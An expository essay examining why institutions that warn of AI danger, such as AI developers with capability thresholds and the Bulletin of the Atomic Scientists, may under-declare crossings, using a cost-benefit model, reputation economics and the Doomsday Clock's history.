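# Why institutions that warn of AI danger may avoid declaring a threshold crossed

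## What it means to declare a danger threshold crossed

A danger threshold is a line, set in advance, past which a danger counts as present or a capability counts as dangerous. Many public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) now refer to such lines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, counts AI among the threats its board weighs when deciding how close the clock should be to midnight. Companies that build the most capable AI models have published lists of abilities they consider dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and they test new models for them. Governments and campaign groups have called for thresholds that every developer would share. A declaration is a public statement by the responsible institution that a danger has crossed its threshold.

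Many warnings describe a danger threshold as close rather than crossed. For example, a clock is set closer to midnight than in any earlier year, or a company says that its newest model is approaching a threshold. Such warnings can continue for years, and a reader can't tell from their wording alone whether the danger is still just short of the threshold or the institution is reluctant to say it has been crossed. The institution may be reluctant because it would lose money, credibility or freedom of action by declaring it.

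Such reluctance in practice is called under-declaration, which means declaring a threshold crossed later or less often than the institution's own evidence and criteria warrant. It differs from a miss, which is a failure to declare when the danger is present. A company with poor tests can miss a danger in good faith. The opposite of a miss is a false alarm, a declaration made when the danger is absent. Outsiders can rarely establish whether a danger is present, so they can rarely prove a miss. Under-declaration is easier to test because outsiders can compare what an institution promised to count as a crossing with what it knew at the time.

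### Gauges, scales and commitments

Warnings about AI come through three different kinds of instrument. One is the symbolic gauge, which depicts how close disaster is. IMD, a business school in Switzerland, has kept an AI Safety Clock since 2024, where midnight represents uncontrolled artificial general intelligence. IMD's researchers set the hands, and nobody has promised to do anything in particular when they move. The Doomsday Clock, the best-known gauge of this kind, has never been set to midnight.

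A graded alert scale sorts a danger into a few named levels. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. A scale lets its issuer raise the alarm in steps, so any reluctance to declare a threshold crossed may show only at the top level. OpenAI began treating a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and made its first Critical designation, also in cybersecurity, that September.

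An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action if a stated threshold is crossed. An example in AI is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, a voluntary policy first published in September 2023 that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Holden Karnofsky helped devise the idea with the evaluation nonprofit METR and later led a rewrite of Anthropic's policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the original aim. If a company had said publicly that it was unsafe to train a model of a certain ability without certain protections, it would have a strong reason to get those protections ready in time.

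Real policies mix these forms. OpenAI attaches promises to the levels of its scale, including a promise to stop development in some circumstances. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's if-then policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

Any warning system has five parts: a measurement, a threshold to compare it with, a declarer who decides whether to announce a crossing, an audience that hears the announcement, and a consequence that may follow. Reluctance or genuine difficulty can affect any of these parts, so each needs its own evidence.

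In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such a small survey of employees leaves room for bias, but it may also have been the best method available.

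The consequences of a declaration are also unsettled. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts did not agree on what companies should do once a model breaches a threshold. An institution has a reason to stay silent if its declaration would trigger a halt, while a declaration that triggers nothing is easy to make but also easy for its audience to ignore.

### The companies' thresholds

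A developer can set a threshold for risk, by stating the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of damage, or for capability, by describing what a model must not be able to do without extra protection. Risk thresholds are better founded in principle but much harder to evaluate reliably, and the leading companies mostly use capability thresholds. Anthropic was the first to publish a policy with such thresholds. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and that legislators in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

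OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and reserves its two levels for severe harm, by which it means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explains High as capability that could amplify existing pathways to such harm and Critical as capability that could open unprecedented new ones. The thresholds themselves are more specific:

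| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new attack strategies given only a broad goal |
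| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical model, whether or not it plans a release. Until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, it commits to "halt further development". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

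Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers AI that could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to make novel ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings and that could plausibly commit sabotage there. The fourth covers AI that automates research, though Anthropic currently evaluates this only for AI research.

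A model crosses that research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. The doubling is measured against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help.

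Doubling the rate of progress here means making as much progress in one year as two years would have brought. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. These gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years bring 9 × 9 = 81, and a developer has doubled its rate of progress when it achieves an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough, since twice the input need not produce twice the progress.

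OpenAI and Anthropic have set different thresholds for the same danger. Their baselines differ, so exact comparison is difficult, but a company that AI had made about three times as fast would be past Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speedup and well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Asking whether AI research has "crossed the threshold" therefore makes little sense without specifying which company's threshold is meant.

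At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether to declare a threshold crossed. They approve the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months, which discuss whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, receive the reports after approval, and the Trust can request an outside review. Otherwise, an outside review is required only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the research threshold. If Anthropic does not declare that threshold crossed, a review that might show it should have is therefore not required unless the Trust requests one.

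Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework critical capability levels. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company must plan mitigations or suspend deployment until it has addressed the risk. The framework defines the misuse levels qualitatively, by how much a model could help someone cause severe harm. Google also uses a lower alert threshold as an early warning. In 2025 it reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). An early warning gives a company time to build safeguards. It also lets the company formally report that a model is close to a critical level without declaring that the model has reached it.

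### Who would declare a shared line crossed

Two international initiatives have tried to move beyond each company's private list. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether its models had breached them, and to monitor "how close a model or system is to such a breach". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

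The companies decide whether to declare a threshold crossed. Home governments may help define thresholds "as appropriate", and outside evaluators may supply results, but each signatory judges how dangerous its model is and whether its mitigations are adequate. The commitments also do not separately require signatories to announce a breach. Signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, and to share more with trusted bodies such as their governments. A company could read this as permission to report a crossing privately.

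At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this would include agreeing when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The agreement did not name anyone to decide whether a particular model had reached that point.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, goes further by asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with robust enforcement. These red lines would be prohibitions, either on uses of AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or on what AI systems can do, such as replicating themselves without human authorisation. The campaign endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society organised the call,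 and its more than 300 prominent signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award.

On who would declare a crossing, the organisers concede that "there is no single global authority for AI". They propose a treaty, national regulators with powers to license and audit, and an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The main attraction of that design here is that it would take the decision away from the companies. It would also turn a declaration from a company's description of its own model into an inspector's accusation that somebody has broken a rule. The inspector may need the cooperation of the accused to prove it.

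The verification body is still a proposal. The organisers' goal for the end of 2026 is only a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that opens them. They cite the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of red lines already in operation, so for now it is the companies that declare a threshold crossed.

### A hypothesis that can fail

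One hypothesis is that institutions that warn of AI danger declare their most serious threshold crossed less readily than they should, because they have reasons to report that the line is near and reasons not to report that it has been crossed. According to Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, Anthropic justified its rewrite of the RSP partly by acknowledging that the burdensome consequences of declaring thresholds had given it an incentive not to declare them. Neither such an incentive nor a lack of declarations proves that an institution is under-declaring, because it may not have acted on the incentive and the danger may be absent. Supporting the hypothesis requires evidence that honest caution would be unlikely to produce.

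Estimates bunched just below a threshold would be one sign that an institution is avoiding declaring it crossed. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up AI had brought to its research as significant but less than the doubling specified in its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, working from the private version of the same document, derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. That figure is strikingly close to two, but it is a single estimate and still below the threshold. Anything that grows past a threshold will first pass through the values just below it. Bunching becomes suspicious when estimates stay there while the other evidence continues to show growth.

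Rewording a threshold as models approach it would also count as evidence of avoidance. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the company replaced that threshold with a more demanding one. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a company that learns how poorly its old wording works will also want to change it, so the direction of the change and the reasons for it matter more than the date.

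Finally, outsiders may see a crossing before the institution announces one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That judgment falls short of a finding that they had. METR could reach it only because Anthropic had shared extensive private data, which a company determined to hide a crossing would be unlikely to do.

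Declarations that come soon after the evidence and require the institution to give something up count against the hypothesis. The sacrifice matters because an institution that stays silent whenever silence benefits it could just as easily make a declaration that requires no sacrifice. Two declarations in 2026 arguably meet both conditions. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, 25 days after announcing that it could not rule this out, and said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models.

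There are signs of both kinds, and the two declarations rule out the strongest form of the claim, that companies never report a crossing. Companies may still report a crossing late, or mainly once they have arranged matters so that declaring it does them little harm. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical.

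## The declarer's costs and benefits

How much evidence an institution wants before it declares a threshold crossed should depend on how much it would lose by declaring. A small decision model makes the connection exact. Let p be the probability that the danger is present, given the institution's own evidence. If the institution declares, it loses K whether or not the danger is real, since it may have to delay a product, build safeguards or answer to regulators. If the alarm is false, it also loses F, mostly through embarrassment and reduced trust. If it stays silent, it loses M if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't.

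An alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of declaring is K + (1 − p)F. The expected cost of silence is pM. Assume for now that a declaration averts M completely. The institution then does better by declaring when

K + (1 − p)F < pM

Collecting the terms that contain p gives K + F < p(M + F), and therefore

p > (K + F) / (M + F)

The right-hand side is how sure the institution must be that the danger threshold has been crossed before it will say so. If K is at least as large as M, this cut-off is 100% or more, so no evidence is enough.

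The cut-offs for society and the institution can be far apart. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, K = 2, F = 3 and M = 100 for society as a whole. The cut-off is then 5/103, or about 5%. If K = 8, F = 2 and M = 10 for the institution, its cut-off is 10/12, or about 83%. The table gives some variations.

| Who decides | K | F | M | Declares if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 2 | 3 | 100 | 5% |
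| Institution | 8 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| Institution that pays nothing for false alarms | 8 | 0 | 10 | 80% |
| Institution for which declaring is cheaper | 2 | 2 | 10 | 33% |
| Institution that bears ten times as much of the harm | 8 | 2 | 100 | 10% |
| Institution for which declaring is dearer | 12 | 2 | 10 | Never |

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of danger at 50%. Society's average loss would be 3.5 if the institution declares and 50 if it stays silent, so society should want a declaration. The institution's own average loss would be 9 if it declares and only 5 if it doesn't, so it says nothing. If its published criteria call for a declaration at society's cut-off, it breaks them by staying silent whenever the probability is between 5% and 83%.

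With these figures, forgiving false alarms lowers the institution's cut-off by only three percentage points, because fear of being wrong was not its main reason for staying silent. Lowering K or raising M has a much larger effect.

### What the costs consist of

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a rough estimate of one such loss in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. He added that rivals sometimes cite the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to sell their own models. Amodei was answering a critic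 and had good reason to make the sacrifice look large. He was also describing what a company loses by holding a model back, and a declaration causes that loss only if it obliges the company to hold the model back. Still, a lead of a few months matters a lot when competitors are close behind, and by October Anthropic itself thought that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

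Much of what a company loses this way is not a loss to society. A customer who can't buy from Anthropic may buy from OpenAI instead, in which case Anthropic loses a sale but the customer loses very little. The example therefore sets K lower for society than for the institution.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), which proposes ways for developers to restrict or withdraw models already in use, warns that the harm to a company from doing so could lead it to set "too high a bar" for acting. That bar corresponds to the cut-off in the cost-benefit model. Legal exposure also adds to K. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed what protects a developer, an evaluator or a government body that discloses a risk before anyone has a mitigation for it. They thought that without some protection, these organizations may have strong reasons to suppress what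 they know.

M is small for an institution that bears little of the harm. Most people hurt by a pandemic or a failed power grid would not be shareholders or employees of the company whose model contributed to it, and courts can't collect more than the company owns. Because misses are so hard to prove, the company may also escape some of the blame. A board that only issues warnings has even less at stake, since it didn't create the danger and few people would blame it for calling the danger close instead of present. The economists Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) observe more generally that professional advisers often care about their reputation for being well informed and not about the decisions that follow from their advice.

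There are exceptions. A disaster traced to one company could destroy it, and a chief executive who believes that AI might kill everyone, including their own family, may privately put M close to society's figure. The model assumes only that the people deciding would feel less of the harm than society would, whatever their motives.

The assumption that declaring averts all of M is generous. If a declaration averts only a fraction e of the harm, the cut-off becomes (K + F)/(eM + F). With e at one half, society's cut-off rises from 5% to about 9%, which is still low. The institution's rises above 100%, so it never declares. A company might well believe that e is small if it expects competitors to carry on regardless, and *Deployment Corrections* lists such coordination problems among the disincentives. A company that sincerely believes declaring would achieve little then stays silent, just as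 one that selfishly wants to avoid the costs does.

### The value of waiting

The analysis so far assumes a one-time choice between declaring and staying silent. In practice the institution can also wait, which is attractive when the top level of a scale can be used only once. If it declares that level and then retracts the declaration, it incurs F. Even if the declaration is correct, the institution has no stronger warning left for whatever comes next.

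Suppose the institution thinks it 90% likely that the danger is present, which is above its cut-off of 83%. Declaring today would cost it 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.2 on average. It could instead wait for a test that will settle the question, and declare only if the test confirms the danger. If r is the probability that a real danger does its harm before the result comes in, waiting costs 0.9 × (10r + 8(1 − r)) = 7.2 + 1.8r on average. This is less than 8.2 as long as r is below about 56%, so the institution would wait even if a real danger had a 50% chance of doing its harm first.

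Society, by contrast, loses 2.3 if the institution declares today and 1.8 + 88.2r if it waits, so waiting is better for society only if r is below about 0.6%. Waiting has some value in both calculations because there is a 10% chance that the test will make a declaration unnecessary. That chance can be worth the risk to the institution because it would lose only slightly more from the harm than from the declaration. Staff can delay a declaration without lying, simply by asking for one more test, which is often a reasonable request.

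By contrast, an institution can repeat the warning "nearly there". This warning usually carries no obligation, so its K is low. It is hard to prove wrong, since a danger that never arrived may still have been close. It also keeps people's attention, which matters to an organisation that depends on press coverage or donations. If a declaration would end attention worth 4 units to the institution, the K of declaring rises from 8 to 12 and the institution never declares. This assumes that interest falls after the announcement. A declaration might instead attract more attention than years of "nearly there", and audiences may tire of the same warning.

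The cost of declaring can also fall over time. K includes only the costs that a company would avoid by staying silent. A company that has already built its safeguards and postponed its release can't recover that money by keeping quiet. If it has spent 6 of the 8 units, K drops to 2 and its cut-off falls from 83% to 33%. The model therefore predicts late declarations at least as much as a failure to declare at all. OpenAI released Astra two days after the Critical rating, which fits this prediction, but a company that sensibly built its safeguards first and had nothing to hide would fit it too.

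### What reputation adds

The model treats lost trust as a fixed amount, but how much trust the declarer loses depends on what the audience infers from the declaration. Economists study this with models of "cheap talk", in which a message matters only because it changes what the listener believes. In Crawford and Sobel's "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), a well-informed sender advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and, in effect, reports only which range applies. A danger scale with a few broad levels is similar, although institutions may also use broad levels because they are easier to understand.

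One kind of reputation is for honesty. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, assumes that the listener is unsure of the adviser's motives and can judge them only by the adviser's conduct. Advisers, including ill-intentioned ones, become credible by being accurate and useful over time. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), who apply the idea to politics in *Reputation Pays*, write that an enemy has a reason to act like a friend until the time comes to exploit the trust it has earned. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how states manage sources of secret intelligence, note that in models of this type, building trust typically comes before exploiting it.

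A good record of reporting minor danger thresholds is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. A company that promptly announces every crossing of its lower thresholds may be honest, or it may be building credibility that it will need when the question is whether it has crossed a threshold that would be much more damaging to announce. More encouragingly, Sobel's theory also implies that an institution that expects to need its audience's trust for many years has a selfish reason to tell the truth now.

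Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, changed one assumption in Sobel's model by studying insiders whose private information about an asset is noisy. Even an honest announcement then sometimes turns out wrong, so the public can't tell a lie from a mistake. An opportunist can therefore mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out, whereas Sobel's adviser eventually gives itself away. Tests of AI capabilities are noisy too, so a company that stays silent can easily, and often truthfully, say that its results were too uncertain to announce.

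Both of these papers assume that a good adviser always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, drops that assumption. His honest adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker suspects that the adviser may be biased and would recommend the same thing whatever the facts. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely at first, and the adviser's information is right 90% of the time. If the adviser is known to be honest and has no future reputation to protect, a warning raises the decision-maker's estimate of the danger from 50% to 90%. If there is an even chance that the adviser is biased and would have warned regardless, the same warning raises it only to about 63%.

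An adviser who expects to be consulted again has a further reason not to warn. In Morris's model, a warning makes the adviser look more like an alarmist, which damages the adviser's reputation even if the danger turns out to be real. An honest adviser who wants people to listen next time may therefore keep quiet about a real danger, even though the adviser values a reputation only for the good it can do later. If the adviser cares enough about future influence, the advice conveys no information at all.

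An honest adviser avoids the message that would seem to confirm the bias its audience suspects. An institution known for alarmism has a reason to hold back a declaration. A company suspected of hiding its products' risks has a reason to avoid sounding reassuring, and so to declare too readily. The leading AI companies face both suspicions, often from different audiences.

A reputation for competence works differently. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives private information about the state of the world and cares only about seeming well informed. An evaluator hears the expert's report, later sees the truth, and compares the two. The paper shows that full honesty is generally impossible when information can take a continuous range of values. In its main examples, experts lean towards what everyone already expected, because a surprising report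 is too likely to look like the product of bad information.

Their simplest case has two states and two possible signals. If the expert's signal is right 80% of the time on average, the expert will report it honestly only when the audience's starting estimate of the danger is between 20% and 80%. Suppose the audience starts at 10% and the expert receives an alarming signal. By Bayes' rule, the danger is now about 31% likely. Safety is still more likely, so an expert who wants to be proved right says that all is well, and listeners who understand this learn nothing from the reassurance. Yet 31% is about six times society's cut-off of 5% in the worked example. Rewarding experts for being right most often can therefore suppress warnings that society would want.

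If the audience starts out 90% sure of the danger, the expert will suppress a reassuring signal for the same reason. The prediction is that experts will conform to their audience's beliefs, under-declaring to sceptics and over-declaring to people who already expect the worst.

*Professional Advice*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), concludes that an expert can credibly convey only the direction of their information, not its intensity, even with a separate message available for every shade of it. An audience might then learn from a warning on a scale that things have got worse, but little about how close the threshold is.

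Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the truth becomes known whatever the expert reports. Warnings about danger often violate this assumption, because a company that declares a model dangerous may withhold it, and then nobody finds out what it would have done. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, built this possibility into a reputation model. In one of their examples, an adviser tells an investor not to fund a start-up, and if the firm goes unfunded, the investor never learns whether the advice was good. When people already lean towards pessimism, experts in the model sometimes recommend against acting even though they privately think acting is better, because inaction hides their mistakes.

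An AI evaluator worried about its own record may find it safest to advise against release, because only a release would test its judgement in public. This gives it a reason to declare a threshold crossed too readily, at least where a declaration would stop the release and the audience already suspects that the AI is dangerous. In this model of expert advice, a highly respected expert can even be less credible than an obscure one, because listeners follow the respected expert's advice more closely and so see less of the evidence that could expose a mistake.

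*When Second Opinions Hurt* (Liu and Sanyal, 2011) considers experts who recommend an action that the decision-maker can cancel on hearing bad news, before anyone knows whether the advice was right. This encourages less well-informed experts to recommend action more often, because their advice may never be tested. Similarly, making a declaration easy to withdraw would weaken the case for waiting, but it could also make careless alarms more common.

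Some experimental evidence supports the idea that reputation distorts reports. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment, some participants received private information and reported on it, and others judged how well informed the reporters were. The reporters often misreported, even in conditions where the theory allows for honesty. But they were individuals playing a short game. In an institution, colleagues, written criteria and sometimes outside reviewers may restrain misreporting.

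### Reasons to declare too readily

Some declarations benefit the company that makes them by showing that its model is capable. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that results on dangerous capabilities often correlate with a model's overall ability, so rivals who see them could learn that they are falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. Customers and investors can also infer from these results that the company is ahead. For example, a model that finds flaws in well-protected software is probably good at writing software too, so a company can announce the danger and the achievement together.

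In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credited the company with some restraint for not releasing the model publicly. He also passed on a friend's remark that outsiders can't separate real concern from "fear mongering being used as a marketing strategy". Amodei presents the months of restricted access as a sacrifice, while a sceptic can describe them as unusually effective advertising. Both could be right, since a company that delays a release can lose sales at first but make its product more desirable later.

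Warnings can bring money and attention elsewhere too. A research group or government office whose budget depends on a threat has a reason to find that the threat has arrived. Competition can strengthen this incentive, since Ottaviani and Sørensen note that experts may want to stand out from each other when only the most successful one gets a reward. A forecaster who was alone in correctly declaring the danger early could become famous, but would gain little from being right as part of a cautious consensus.

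A declaration can also serve a company's political interests if it encourages governments to adopt rules that a large company can afford and a small rival can't. The evidence on motive is hard to interpret, though, because Amodei counts Anthropic's part in California's AI safety law, SB 53, among the decisions that hurt it commercially. A declaration can help legally too, because a company that has warned its customers can argue that they knew the risk. But the warning also proves that the company knew, so a lawyer might advise for or against declaring.

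In the model, a benefit from declaring is subtracted from K. For the institution with K = 8, F = 2 and M = 10, if declaring brings publicity worth 6, net K is 2 and the cut-off falls from 83% to 33%, closer to society's 5%. If the publicity is worth 9, net K is −1 and the cut-off is about 8%, still slightly above society's. At 10, the cut-off reaches zero and the institution will declare on any evidence. Above 10, it gains by declaring even when it knows there is no danger. Because the institution bears so little of the harm, a fairly small change in the benefit can make a reluctant institution declare too readily.

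The direction of the bias is therefore an empirical question, and it may differ between institutions or between two thresholds at the same company. Outsiders can't observe K, F or M directly, but they can look at what happens when one of them changes. If cost keeps a company silent, the company should declare more readily after a policy revision lowers that cost. If publicity is the motive, declarations should cluster around product launches and funding rounds, and should rarely stop a release. A board that sells nothing and has promised no action is a simpler case because it faces few of the commercial costs and benefits, which makes the scale itself easier to examine.

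## The Doomsday Clock: a scale whose end cannot be declared

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has such a board. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin in 1945, and the Doomsday Clock first appeared in 1947, on the cover of its first issue as a magazine. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband was a physicist on the bomb project, drew a clock to suggest that little time remained to bring atomic weapons under control. According to the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), she put the hand at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye".

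Until his death in 1973, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, alone decided when to move the Clock. He talked constantly with scientists and other experts inside and outside governments, and explained each setting in the magazine. The board of directors then took over. In 2008 it voted to split into two bodies, one of which, the Science and Security Board, now sets the Clock. Its members are experts on nuclear weapons, climate and technology, and they consult a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

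The board members set the clock by discussion. They look at figures such as the number of nuclear weapons and the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, consider what leaders are doing about them, and talk until they agree. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in an interview for The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody feeds data into a computer and reads off the time. Reaching agreement can be difficult. When the board made its largest move, in 1991, members and some sponsors disagreed at first, as the editors admitted in an editorial that the Bulletin has republished as *A new era* (2023).

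The Bulletin describes the Clock as a metaphor for how close people are to destroying the world with technologies of their own making. Kennette Benedict, who wrote *Doomsday Clockwork* after ten years as the Bulletin's director, insisted that it is "not a forecasting tool". She compared the board to a doctor who combines test results with what the patient says. On this account, a setting of 85 seconds to midnight is not a probability and doesn't mean that a catastrophe is due soon. When Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes in 1949, his magazine likewise told readers that they had reason for deep alarm, but that it was not advising them that "doomsday is near".

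However, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the board's latest annual statement, also presents the Clock as a universally recognised indicator of the world's vulnerability to catastrophe. An indicator should mean roughly the same thing from year to year, and past settings give some idea of whether the Clock does.

### The settings since 1947

The reasons below condense those in the Bulletin's own history, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

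| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 min | Starting position |
| 1949 | 3 min | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 min | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1960 | 7 min | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation; scientists cooperate |
| 1963 | 12 min | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | 7 min | Regional wars; French and Chinese nuclear weapons |
| 1969 | 10 min | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
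| 1972 | 12 min | US–Soviet treaties on missiles and missile defence |
| 1974 | 9 min | First Indian nuclear test |
| 1980 | 7 min | Stalled arms talks |
| 1981 | 4 min | Soviet war in Afghanistan; harder US nuclear policy |
| 1984 | 3 min | Near-collapse of US–Soviet dialogue |
| 1988 | 6 min | Treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles |
| 1990 | 10 min | Fall of the Berlin Wall |
| 1991 | 17 min | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty; end of the Cold War |
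| 1995 | 14 min | Fading hopes of disarmament; poorly secured nuclear sites |
| 1998 | 9 min | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests |
| 2002 | 7 min | Fear of nuclear terrorism; US rejection of arms treaties |
| 2007 | 5 min | North Korean test; climate change considered for the first time |
| 2010 | 6 min | US–Russian arms talks; Copenhagen climate conference |
| 2012 | 5 min | Little progress on nuclear weapons or climate |
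| 2015 | 3 min | Nuclear modernisation; unchecked climate change |
| 2017 | 2½ min | Greater danger and continued inaction |
| 2018 | 2 min | Nuclear and climate threats; misuse of information technology |
| 2020 | 100 sec | The same threats; leaders' rejection of negotiation |
| 2023 | 90 sec | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 sec | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 sec | Aggressive great powers; collapse of cooperation |

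Of the 27 moves, 19 were towards midnight and eight were away from it. Five of those eight followed a major arms treaty. The size of the arsenals seems to matter less, since the hand stood as far back as 14 minutes to midnight in 1995, when the world still had more than 40,000 nuclear weapons. Most of the reasons for the moves concern the direction of events, such as whether governments were making agreements or abandoning them. The setting therefore behaves rather like a running total of good and bad news, which can drift to an extreme after a series of mildly bad years even if the danger is no greater than in some earlier, more frightening year. This history fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's conclusion that experts can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its intensity.

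The best-known oddity in the Clock's history is that it did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The hand stayed at seven minutes to midnight, and in 1963 Rabinowitch moved it back to 12. Airminded's *Five to* (2007), a post on a history blog, points out that the Clock makes the 1960s look like the sanest period before the early 1990s. Benedict says the hand stayed put during the crisis because too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Even UnHerd's critical article *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) accepts that the crisis ended too quickly for the Clock to be reset. Rabinowitch said he meant the Clock to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of the power struggle.

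That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it makes the Clock a poor alarm. If a nuclear war were about to start, the hand would probably still be where the board had set it in January. Writers in the magazine could give warnings that the Clock did not. Wargowski (2022), in *Deja vu and nuclear roulette*, recalls a guest editorial that the scientist Harrison Brown wrote during the crisis. Brown told readers that midnight was upon them, while the Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight.

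The board has also widened the range of threats it considers. It first included climate change, developments in the life sciences and other new technologies in 2007, and it now includes AI. Adding threats brings the hand closer to midnight even if none of them is growing. Suppose nuclear war has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation in a given year. If the board then adds three independent threats with a chance of 0.5% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.995³, or about 2.5%. The figure more than doubles because the board counts more threats. Adding threats makes comparison with settings before 2007 "impossible", according to Stephen Schwartz, who is quoted in The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock*.

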